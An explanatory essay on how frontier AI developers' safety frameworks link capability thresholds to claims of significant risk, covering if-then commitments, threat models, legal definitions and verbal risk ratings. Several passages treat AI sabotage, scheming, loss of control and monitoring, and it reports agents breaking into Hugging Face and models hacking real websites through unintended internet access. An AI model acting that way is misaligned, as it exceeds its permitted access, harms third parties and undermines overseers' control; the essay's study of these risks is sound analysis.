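# How threat models for advanced AI link capability thresholds to claims of significant risk

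## Why AI developers reason from capabilities to risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do a wide variety of tasks, from answering questions to writing software. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments initiated at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, uses the term in this sense. Three leading developers of frontier models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each publish a policy for handling models according to what the models can do. These policies rest on the inference that a model with a certain ability poses a serious risk unless someone adds protections.

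Developers use structured tests, called evaluations, to find out what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation may be as simple as a set of virology exam questions, or it may be a costly trial in which people without laboratory training attempt a task with the model's help while a control group attempts it without. The trial measures uplift, meaning how much better an actor does with the model than with the other tools available. If a beginner would do just as well with a search engine and a textbook, the model provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

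A safeguard is a measure that keeps a model's ability from leading to harm. Some safeguards limit what users can get out of a model. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate programs called classifiers to screen requests and answers. Users sometimes get round these limits with carefully built prompts, which is called jailbreaking. Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has a copy of them can undo the refusal training.

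A developer's safety framework is a published policy that states its capability thresholds and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer considers the risk serious enough to need stronger safeguards. Each threshold should be based on a threat model, which describes who or what could cause harm with or through the AI system, by what steps, how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

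### The if-then commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these ideas in 2023, described the usual rule in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. If a model has capability X, its developer needs to have a matching mitigation Y in place, and should delay deployment or further development if Y isn't ready in time. Karnofsky called rules of this form "if-then commitments".

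In the primer's example, capability X is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, such as a chemical or biological one. Karnofsky called this a tripwire. Mitigation Y requires the developer to deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice, and to store the weights only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

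In practice, the rule has to take effect before a model reaches the tripwire. Most evaluations use tasks easier than the dangerous one, so they can show that a model is far from the tripwire but not exactly when it gets there. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, requiring the safeguards once tests suggest the capability is near. If a model fails the easier tests, its developer has to do little beyond the testing.

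The frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in how they connect capability thresholds to safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling pathogens. Google DeepMind's first framework listed thresholds and possible mitigations but left matching them for later.

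### Why capability became the trigger

Aviation regulators can look up how often aircraft have crashed and why, but there is no comparable record for pandemics started with a chatbot's help, since none have happened. Anthropic (2026) says its policy originally addressed risks that did not exist when the company wrote it but could emerge quickly. Language models in September 2023 were essentially chat interfaces; by early 2026 they could browse the web, run code and carry out long series of actions without supervision. Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

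Waiting for harm to appear before acting is reasonable for some risks. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of fraud. If AI made fraud much easier, early incidents would push banks to spend more on detection, and losses might never grow very large. A released pathogen leaves much less room to learn this way, because the first incident could be the catastrophe. Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies have already caught criminals and state-associated groups using their tools, so analysts can compare their predictions with at least some real harm.

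Capability became the trigger partly because a developer can test it before release. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment describes the ideal experiment. Determined people with moderate time and money but no relevant expertise would get basic equipment and the model, and would be asked to make and release a weapon. Their results would be compared with those of a control group without the model. No one could run this experiment, but a developer can run tests using harmless tasks of similar difficulty, or check whether the model knows the relevant science. Developers have no similar way to find out how many people want to start a pandemic, or what has stopped them so far.

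There was also a political reason for starting from capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by the evaluation non-profit METR under its earlier name, ARC Evals, argued that the idea should appeal both to people who thought AI might be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, and to people who thought it was too early to worry. A rule that halts development where dangerous capabilities appear, and lets it continue where they don't, gives each group what it should want given its own forecast. METR added the condition that the evaluations be accurate enough. Both groups must also agree that the capability would be dangerous if it did appear, a condition that gets less attention. Someone who thinks a lack of expert advice was never what stopped terrorists from building biological weapons has no reason to accept the rule, whatever the test results.

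Finally, thresholds helped companies plan. A developer that expects to reach a threshold in two years knows roughly when it needs better security and can hire for it. Anthropic credits its policy with this effect and cites the classifiers it built to meet its own requirements on chemical and biological weapons.

### From company policy to law

On a 2023 page, METR asked developers for five things: limits on the capabilities they were prepared to handle, the protections those limits depended on, evaluations to give early warning, a plan to pause if protections fell behind, and some way for outsiders to check. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a developer might have to commit to an indefinite pause. It also said voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

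Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. OpenAI followed in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had a framework by mid-2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. They promised to state when severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds, including thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose severe risks.

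At the Seoul summit, the companies made a promise about risk, but most of them went on to publish frameworks about capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025, and found capability thresholds in nine of them. The most common threat models are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Substituting capability for risk made sense because it is much easier to test what a model can do than how probable a catastrophe is. But each company then needs an argument connecting its thresholds to the risks it promised to control.

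Lawmakers then adopted the same approach. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. The framework must cover the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk" (text reproduced by METR), but the developer decides where to set them. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states with frontier-AI laws. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do.

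Anthropic, the first company to make an if-then commitment, has since weakened the "then" side. Its original policy committed it to keep its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a set of plans for itself and a separate, more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem, in which the developers with the weakest protections set the pace if one developer pauses while others carry on. METR had anticipated the problem in 2023 and proposed an escape clause that a company could use only if it said openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

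Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people, and pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise them. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but raised the concern that other developers would treat the change as an excuse. Anthropic has loosened its promises about how it will respond to risk, but it still infers risk from capability. Its current policy contains a table that matches capability thresholds to the safeguards they call for.

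### What the "if" takes for granted

In Karnofsky's example, the rule specifies what a developer should do once a model can coach a beginner through making a weapon. The rule depends on the claim that this ability makes a mass-casualty attack appreciably more likely, but it does not explain why that would be so. For the claim to hold, there must be people who would attempt such an attack, and lack of expertise must be a large part of what stops them, as opposed to lack of materials or equipment, or fear of getting caught. They must also be able to turn the model's advice into working laboratory steps. Testing the model alone cannot establish whether these conditions hold, because they concern the world outside it.

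METR argued in 2023 that someone with enough biological expertise could probably already build a dangerous weapon, so a model that makes expertise widely available increases the number of people who could do it. The argument is plausible but only a few sentences long. A year later, Karnofsky observed that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He did not fault them for this, since thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving. But he listed a plausible threat model first among his criteria for a good tripwire, and admitted that the threat modelling for all six tripwires he proposed had yet to reach the stage of an in-depth public report.

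Definitions of capability thresholds tend to obscure the gap between capability and risk. OpenAI defines its thresholds as abilities that could meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, so a model that reaches one raises the risk by definition. The open question is whether the concrete ability listed for the threshold, such as helping a novice create a known biological threat, meets that definition. Google DeepMind instead traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm along them. If that analysis is right, a model without those abilities cannot cause harm by those paths, but having them may not be enough, because a path may also require a willing attacker or a failure of defence.

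Companies sometimes find that a capability threshold no longer matches the threat model behind it. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat the company had in mind, according to its policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

### Thresholds in use by late 2026

As Karnofsky noted in 2024, a model that fails easy tests falls short of a capability threshold on almost any reading of it. While models were this weak, developers could release them without deciding exactly how dangerous a model at the threshold would be. That changed in 2025. Anthropic activated its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections in May, and several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

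OpenAI first published the framework that defines its High and Critical capability levels in December 2023, well before any model came near those levels. By July 2026 it was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, though not in AI self-improvement, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

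OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model broadly that day, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The decision depended on judging how much danger the ability creates and how much of that danger the protections remove.

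Anthropic has found that its judgements of this kind persuade others less than it had hoped. It expected that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. Instead, its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could neither argue strongly that the risk was low nor show that it was high. It applied the safeguards anyway, but concedes that its own uncertainty is a weak case for asking the rest of the industry to do the same.

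## What a threat model contains

When a developer treats a model as dangerous because of its capabilities, the threat model should explain why. Writers on AI risk often use several related terms loosely, so an example helps to distinguish them. Suppose a model can accurately explain how to grow a dangerous virus and answer as many follow-up questions as a user asks.

The hazard is the thing that could do harm, in this case the model's knowledge of virology. A risk pathway is one way that harm could happen. For example, a few people with no training might follow the model's instructions, grow the virus, release it in a city and start an epidemic. A threat model usually covers several pathways, with some judgement about which deserve attention. A risk model adds numbers to the steps so that an analyst can calculate a figure such as expected deaths per year. A safety case is an argument, backed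 by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Its writers need a threat model to know which dangers to address, and then have to show that the safeguards deal with them.

Threat modelling comes from computer security. An engineer building a payment system, for example, maps its parts, lists who might attack it and what they would want, and looks for ways they could get in. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the AI version as "adapted from cybersecurity and national security domains". The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

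Threat modelling works less well for AI than for a payment system, because the engineer has a diagram of the payment system but nobody has a diagram of everything people might do with a general-purpose model. Most of the harm would also happen in places the developer doesn't control. Estimates of frontier AI risk are mostly qualitative, according to the Frontier Model Forum, and the numbers that do exist often come from asking experts. The Forum defines threat modelling as the study of how "threat actors" might use AI, which fits terrorists and criminals but fits less well when the source of the harm is the model itself.

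### The parts, in Anthropic's version

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the first under version 3 of its scaling policy, covers the threat of sabotage by AI models under five headings: the threat, the role of AI, the potential magnitude, the likelihood, and why the threat is a priority.

AI developers or governments may come to rely heavily on models, for example to write critical code. The threat is that a model could then use its access to manipulate decisions or plant security holes, making a later catastrophe more likely. A model might do this because it pursues dangerous goals, either persistently or only in some situations. It might also make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

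The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August version of Anthropic's threat model explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, and he thinks the exclusion is wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mowshowitz argues that most of the damage in the events leading up to the break-in was incidental, including some accidental corruption of OpenAI's own training process. An accident of that kind could count as part of the threat under Anthropic's February description but not under its August one.

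In the entry for the role of AI, the model causes the harm autonomously, whereas in the threat models for weapons, people cause the harm and the model helps them. When the model only helps, an evaluator mainly has to assess its abilities. A model that acts alone also needs a reason to act, so the evaluator has to assess its propensities too.

Anthropic measures the magnitude of sabotage by its effect on other catastrophes. It prioritizes sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a transformative global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2 percent to 3 percent. Anthropic reasons that such sabotage would carry about half the expected harm of the catastrophes. The arithmetic is correct, but it gives the expected harm if sabotage occurs. Estimating the current risk also requires multiplying by the probability of sabotage, and any error in the estimates for the other catastrophes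 carries over into the result.

For likelihood, Anthropic describes two situations and gives no number. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people reviewed all their work closely, serious sabotage would be very unlikely. If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, such sabotage would be "highly plausible", depending on the extent to which the models had dangerous goals and how closely people watched them. The likelihood therefore depends on which situation the company is in, and the rest of the analysis has to establish that. In February it was somewhere between the two. Anthropic was already making heavy use of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, for coding and other work, but described it as not fully reliable on tasks that take a specialist hours.

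Under the last heading, Anthropic explains why it picked sabotage ahead of other threats. One reason is the possible size of the harm. Another is that Anthropic expects the work to give it early experience with problems it will need to solve for other threats. The second reason is a good one for studying sabotage, but it has no bearing on how dangerous sabotage is.

The February report covers four threat models.

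| Threat model | How the harm would come about | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power, or models with dangerous goals cause catastrophes themselves | Very low |
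| Non-novel chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources gain access to weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced groups, including teams with expert backing, create weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings take the safeguards into account and are given in words, without published probabilities. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for the first of these threats from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, who leaned towards "medium", complained that the conclusion ends up "kind of vibey" without strict definitions of these terms.

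### How a threat gets on the list

A developer could write a threat model for almost any risk. Anthropic also works on issues such as child safety, political bias and the labour market, but says that concentrating on a few catastrophic risks helps it develop robust safeguards better than dividing its effort among many risks would. An appendix to the February report gives its criteria for choosing which risks to concentrate on.

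Anthropic prioritizes threats mainly by expected damages, which means multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. It sometimes makes rough estimates of this sum and at other times reasons informally. AI must also clearly add to the risk that other technologies and background conditions already create. Attacks that have been rare or not very damaging in the past get lower priority unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. Anthropic also gives some weight to whether work on one threat helps with others, and to whether a threat would come with so little warning that prevention is the only sensible approach.

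Comparison with history is a useful check on threat models, and it counts most against the one for novel weapons, because no attack has ever done more damage than COVID-19. The case for including this threat model depends on the claim that AI could lead to such an attack. Anthropic calls the model "inherently uncertain".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires any category of risk the company tracks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, has almost the same list but doesn't include "measurable" as a separate entry. Its definition of "plausible" includes a form of that test, because analysts must be able to identify a causal pathway to the outcome and define at least one scenario along it that they can simulate. "Net new" means that nobody can currently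 bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of attacker, or for that cost, using existing tools without general-purpose AI. The Frontier Model Forum names four features: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and harm that is sudden or potentially irreversible.

These lists overlap a good deal, but they treat likelihood differently. Anthropic wants threats that are likely as well as damaging. The Forum says a risk can be credible even if it is improbable, and that some harms are large enough to include anyway. Meta asks whether a pathway exists. This is a reasonable way to decide what to investigate, but it means that a threat's inclusion in a company's framework is only weak evidence that the threat is probable. People who cite the frameworks as proof of danger are reading too much into them.

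It makes sense to require that a danger be measurable, because a company can't apply an if-then rule to a danger it has no way to test for. But this requirement can also keep a danger off the list simply because the science is immature. Meta acknowledges this for loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct or shut down an AI system. It says further threat models in that area may be just as important, but leaves them aside until researchers can assess them rigorously. It also leaves catastrophes that unfold gradually, or that people could partly remedy, to other company processes.

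The choice of criteria can determine whether a threat model includes an entire category of risk. OpenAI and Meta include cyberattacks, but Anthropic leaves them out of its priority threats. Mowshowitz finds this omission odd, even granting that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

### Working backwards from the catastrophe

Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how AI might help cause it, or start with what a model can do and ask what that could lead to. The Frontier Model Forum says good threat modelling usually combines the two. Its members use expert workshops, forecasting studies, historical comparisons and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out how a crisis might develop.

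Meta starts by naming a catastrophic outcome it must try to prevent. It then looks for "threat scenarios", its term for risk pathways, that could be sufficient to produce that outcome. Next it identifies the abilities and propensities a model would need for each scenario, and finally it tests whether the model could "substantially contribute". Meta justifies this order by arguing that the outcomes worth preventing change more slowly than the abilities of any given model.

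One outcome Meta considers is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario, small cells of such people gain the ability to carry out complex laboratory procedures. The example capabilities are graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry, doctoral-level proficiency in the relevant specialty, skill at explaining technical material to non-experts, and knowledge of how to make an attack more likely to work. The scenario depends on people succeeding at laboratory work, but these capabilities mostly involve knowing and explaining things. Meta may have good reasons to think that one leads to the other, but outside readers can't check them because Meta withholds the individual steps and tasks while it works out how to balance transparency against security.

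### A pathway as an argument

Writing out a pathway to harm as six premises makes it easier to examine the step from a test result to a claim of significant risk. Each premise needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The tests measure the capability that matters. This needs studies comparing test scores with performance on the real task, or on the closest thing anyone can safely try.
2. The model has the capability. Here the evidence is the test results themselves, from evaluators who tried hard to get the model's best performance. Meta, for example, typically tests models before adding safety measures.
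3. Someone could use the capability and would do so, or the model itself could and would. For human attackers this calls for intelligence about existing groups, records of past attempts, and knowledge of who can get materials. For the model it calls for tests of propensity and records of how it behaves in ordinary use.
4. Using it makes success more likely. The best evidence is a controlled trial of uplift. Specialists can also judge which step has usually stopped attackers.
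5. The resulting harm would be severe. This is a matter for epidemiologists, engineers and historians of past disasters, and much of the evidence has nothing to do with AI.
6. Safeguards do not remove enough of the risk. This needs determined attempts to break the safeguards, monitoring data from real use, and some account of defences outside the company, such as vaccines or software patches.

A developer can internally investigate the first two premises and its own part of the sixth. For much of the rest, it relies on other people's knowledge, some of which is secret.

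The last four premises behave roughly like factors in a product. For an attack by people, the added harm to expect is the number of attempts, times the increase in the chance of success, times the harm from a successful attack, times the share of attempts the safeguards miss. Take some invented numbers. Ten groups try over a decade, the model raises each group's chance of success from 1 percent to 3 percent, a success kills 10,000 people, and safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. The model then adds 200 expected deaths. If the number of groups is really one in a hundred years, so 0.1 per decade, the answer is 2. The model is the same in both cases, and so are its test scores. (The product is also too simple, because a capable model might tempt more groups to try.)

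Anthropic's August analysis of misalignment expresses risk as the product of three terms: the probability that a given form of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that nothing prevents. Mowshowitz accepts the formula, which is true by definition, but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

The second premise can be true even when the conclusion is false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two findings are compatible because the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by automation, which Anthropic treats as a possible early warning of a much larger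 acceleration.

If the tests behind the first premise are bad, developers know less about the risk, but the risk itself is no lower. Showing that any of the other five premises is false does rule out the pathway. Someone arguing that a model poses a significant risk therefore needs all six premises to hold for at least one pathway. To argue that the risk is low, they need to show that just one of those five is false, but they must do so for every pathway, including those nobody has thought of.

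### Can a list of pathways cover the total risk?

The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) names eight pathways to harm, ranging from models quietly underperforming on safety research to models escaping the company's control. It uses eight numbered claims to argue that the total risk from misalignment is low. The first six claims cover the eight pathways, Claim 7 ("Threat modeling is sufficient") covers any other pathway, and Claim 8 sets aside misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. Judging by the table of contents, the first six claims take up about 36 pages and the seventh about two.

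Mowshowitz rejects Claim 7. He calls the list useful and even necessary, but denies that ruling out these eight dangers rules out the others. In his view, Anthropic often picks the clearest or strongest form of a danger, shows that this form is unlikely, and concludes that the danger in general is unlikely. This can easily go wrong, because people are often best prepared for the clearest form of a problem.

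Mowshowitz also borrows an idea from machine learning. Researchers judge a model on a "held-out test set", examples they kept out of its training, because good results on the training examples might only show that the model memorised them. He thinks the eight pathways would be evidence about unexpected dangers if Anthropic had built its defences without thinking about those eight in particular, and the defences had handled them anyway. But if a company lists eight problems and then prepares for them, those problems are like training examples, and handling them might not show that its defences would work against dangers it didn't list.

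This argument looks right and could be taken further. If the safeguards work on the listed pathways, a growing share of the remaining risk must come from unlisted ones, which could end up mattering most. Mowshowitz does not go that far. He agrees that catastrophe in the near term is unlikely, though less unlikely than people would like to think. The argument shows that a list of solved problems is poor evidence that the remaining risk is small, but it does not show that the risk is large.

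Anthropic's February and August reports list eight pathways, while its April update for a model called Mythos Preview lists six and has a heading for others. Meta is more open about the limits of its threat modeling, saying it "cannot claim to have anticipated all potential threat scenarios". When it rates a model "moderate or lower", it therefore considers the model safe to deploy broadly without specific safeguards against the scenarios and outcomes in its framework, which is narrower than claiming that the model is safe.

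A better way to address unlisted pathways than lengthening the list is to find a condition that every pathway depends on and show that it is absent. This was easy while models were bad at long, complicated tasks, because that weakness ruled out unforeseen plans as well as listed ones. Anthropic argued partly in this way in its 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4. It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Anthropic took significant reassurance from these general points but did not find them sufficient on their own, and it added an analysis of individual pathways.

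The August report makes a similar general argument in its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. If a model cannot scheme in secret, Anthropic should notice trouble on many pathways, including unlisted ones. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now, but even a complete lack of covert capabilities would not give him high assurance, because harm could happen without secrecy.

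Meta takes a comparable approach to loss of control. It focuses on people's ability to evaluate a system before deployment and monitor it in operation, both of which they need to stay in control, rather than listing the catastrophes that might follow, many of which it considers impossible to foresee. In internal research, Meta found that many routes to loss of control involve the failure of these mechanisms. Because this finding covers "many" routes rather than all, protecting the mechanisms might not cover every unforeseen one.

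Monitoring can also reveal pathways that nobody predicted, provided it covers more than the predicted ones. Anthropic's monitors search for sabotage, deception, weakened security and anything that contributes to one of the eight pathways. Mowshowitz would add a category for behaviour that the monitor cannot explain, and would check a random sample of everything, including steps that look harmless. He cites an Anthropic evaluation in which models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions. Anthropic found out only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

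## What counts as a significant risk

Someone who calls a model a "significant risk" could mean that the possible harm is severe, as when one attack could kill thousands of people, or that the harm has an appreciable probability. They could also mean that the expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) is high, or that the risk is greater than society should accept. This last meaning depends on values as well as facts, because people will accept more danger from something that benefits them.

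Two invented cases show that a risk can be significant in some of these senses but not in others. In the first, a model creates a one-in-a-million chance each year that terrorists start a pandemic and kill 20 million people. In the second, a model's bad medical advice kills about 500 users a year, one at a time, while its good advice saves 5,000. Suppose "severe" harm means more than 1,000 deaths in one event, an "appreciable" chance means at least 1 percent a year, and "high" expected harm means at least 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that society accepts an event with more than 1,000 deaths only if its chance is below one in ten million a year, and accepts smaller accidents if the product prevents more deaths than it causes.

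| Test | Pandemic | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm in one event? | Yes, 20 million deaths | No, one death at a time |
| Appreciable probability? | No, one in a million a year | Yes, almost certain |
| High expected harm? | No, 20 deaths a year | Yes, 500 deaths a year |
| More than society should accept? | Yes, ten times the limit | No, it saves more lives than it costs |

The two cases get opposite answers on every test, so two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether either case is a significant risk. The expected harm in the pandemic case also depends heavily on the pandemic's probability. At one chance in 10,000 a year, the expected harm is 2,000 deaths a year, four times that of the medical advice case.

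Expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity, is harder to use when the harm could be human extinction. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, points out that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. Expected harm is then infinite too, for careful and reckless releases alike. The paper suggests using a principle from British safety regulation, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a risk typically meets this standard once reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth.

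ALARP doesn't fully escape the problem. If survival has infinite value, no cost of reducing extinction risk is excessive, so someone still has to give survival a finite value. Among the roughly eight billion people now alive, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths. Including future generations raises the figure, and Koessler and colleagues think anyone setting a limit has to make value judgements, including how much those generations should count.

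### Definitions in law and company policy

California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

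An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A billion-dollar cyberattack in which criminals closely direct the model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. The medical advice in the invented example also seems to fall outside it, however many people it kills, because the deaths don't come from a single incident.

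The law defines severity precisely but gives no figure for probability. A developer and a regulator could agree that a model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing such an incident and still disagree about whether that chance is "material".

The EU's AI Act has no figures for either. The European Commission's *Article 3* text defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. A "systemic risk" is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The effects must also be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the models. This definition is much broader than the Californian one, since widespread discrimination could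 qualify even if nobody died.

Article 3 measures the relevant capabilities against the most advanced models, so the standard moves as models improve. On a literal reading, a risk could stop being systemic once ordinary models had the same ability, even if it was just as dangerous. The Act also has a much simpler test. As Koessler and colleagues note, it classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A model can therefore get this label before anyone has estimated the probability of harm.

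The fourth meaning, acceptability, appears in the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts, including Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, led the drafting of its safety chapter. Companies that sign the chapter promise to specify their own criteria for acceptable systemic risk, judge whether a model meets them, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

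OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework counts harm as "severe" if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, which is a much higher bar than California sets for catastrophe. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, for the gravest harms AI might do, such as threats to humanity's survival or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents. An incident that killed 60 people would therefore be a catastrophe under Californian law, but it would fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it and would probably not be what Anthropic means by catastrophic risk.

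Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) use a much broader definition in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which includes severe harm to human rights, worsening inequality and unwelcome changes in a society's values. They worry that focusing on single catastrophic events draws attention away from slower damage caused by models already in use. Their definition covers that damage, but it would be hard to tell when a change in values had become severe.

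None of these definitions gives a probability. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies seemed to focus more on whether a capability could cause large-scale harm than on how likely that harm was. They warned that this could make capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may never get access to the model and defences may improve.

### Ratings in words

Anthropic rates the size of each risk in phrases such as "very low" and "low", but nobody can check these ratings without a probability range for each phrase. The ratings describe what *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls residual risk, which remains after safeguards, as opposed to inherent risk, which exists before them.

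One reader might take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean a 1 in 100 chance per year, while another might take it to mean 1 in 100,000. Five years without a catastrophe would be unsurprising on either reading, and if one happened, Anthropic could say that unlikely events sometimes happen. Stating a probability range wouldn't fully solve this, because catastrophes are too rare to provide a track record. But critics could argue that the range was too low or compare it with another company's. They could also ask Anthropic to forecast smaller, more frequent incidents, and then score its forecasts.

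The phrases also don't make clear which kind of significance Anthropic is rating. Its February rating was higher for novel chemical and biological weapons than for non-novel ones. Anthropic may have thought an attack with a novel weapon was more likely or would do more damage, or it may just have been more uncertain about such an attack.

Anthropic judges the risk to be low for each of its priority threats. It then says that its development and deployment of AI pass "a societal cost-benefit test", because they keep the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things. Readers who agree that the risks are low still can't check this claim, because Anthropic quantifies neither the risks nor the benefits.

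Vague ratings could also be hard to challenge in court. Senate Bill 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A regulator would probably find it easier to show that an estimate of "less than one in 100,000" was unreasonable than that a rating of "low" was.

Verbal ratings can show whether a risk has grown or shrunk. When Anthropic raised its sabotage rating in August 2026, readers learned that it thought the danger had grown. Analysts who use numbers can give a range, such as 1 to 5 percent or 10,000 to 100,000 deaths, because a single figure might suggest more precision than anyone has. Koessler and colleagues call such scales semi-quantitative. Even a wide range rules out some values, and its width reflects the uncertainty.

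### The case for numerical limits

Regulators in older industries often use risk thresholds, which are limits on the probability and severity of harm itself, and rarely rely on words like "low". In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Where an industry sets two limits like this, risks between them must commonly be made "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

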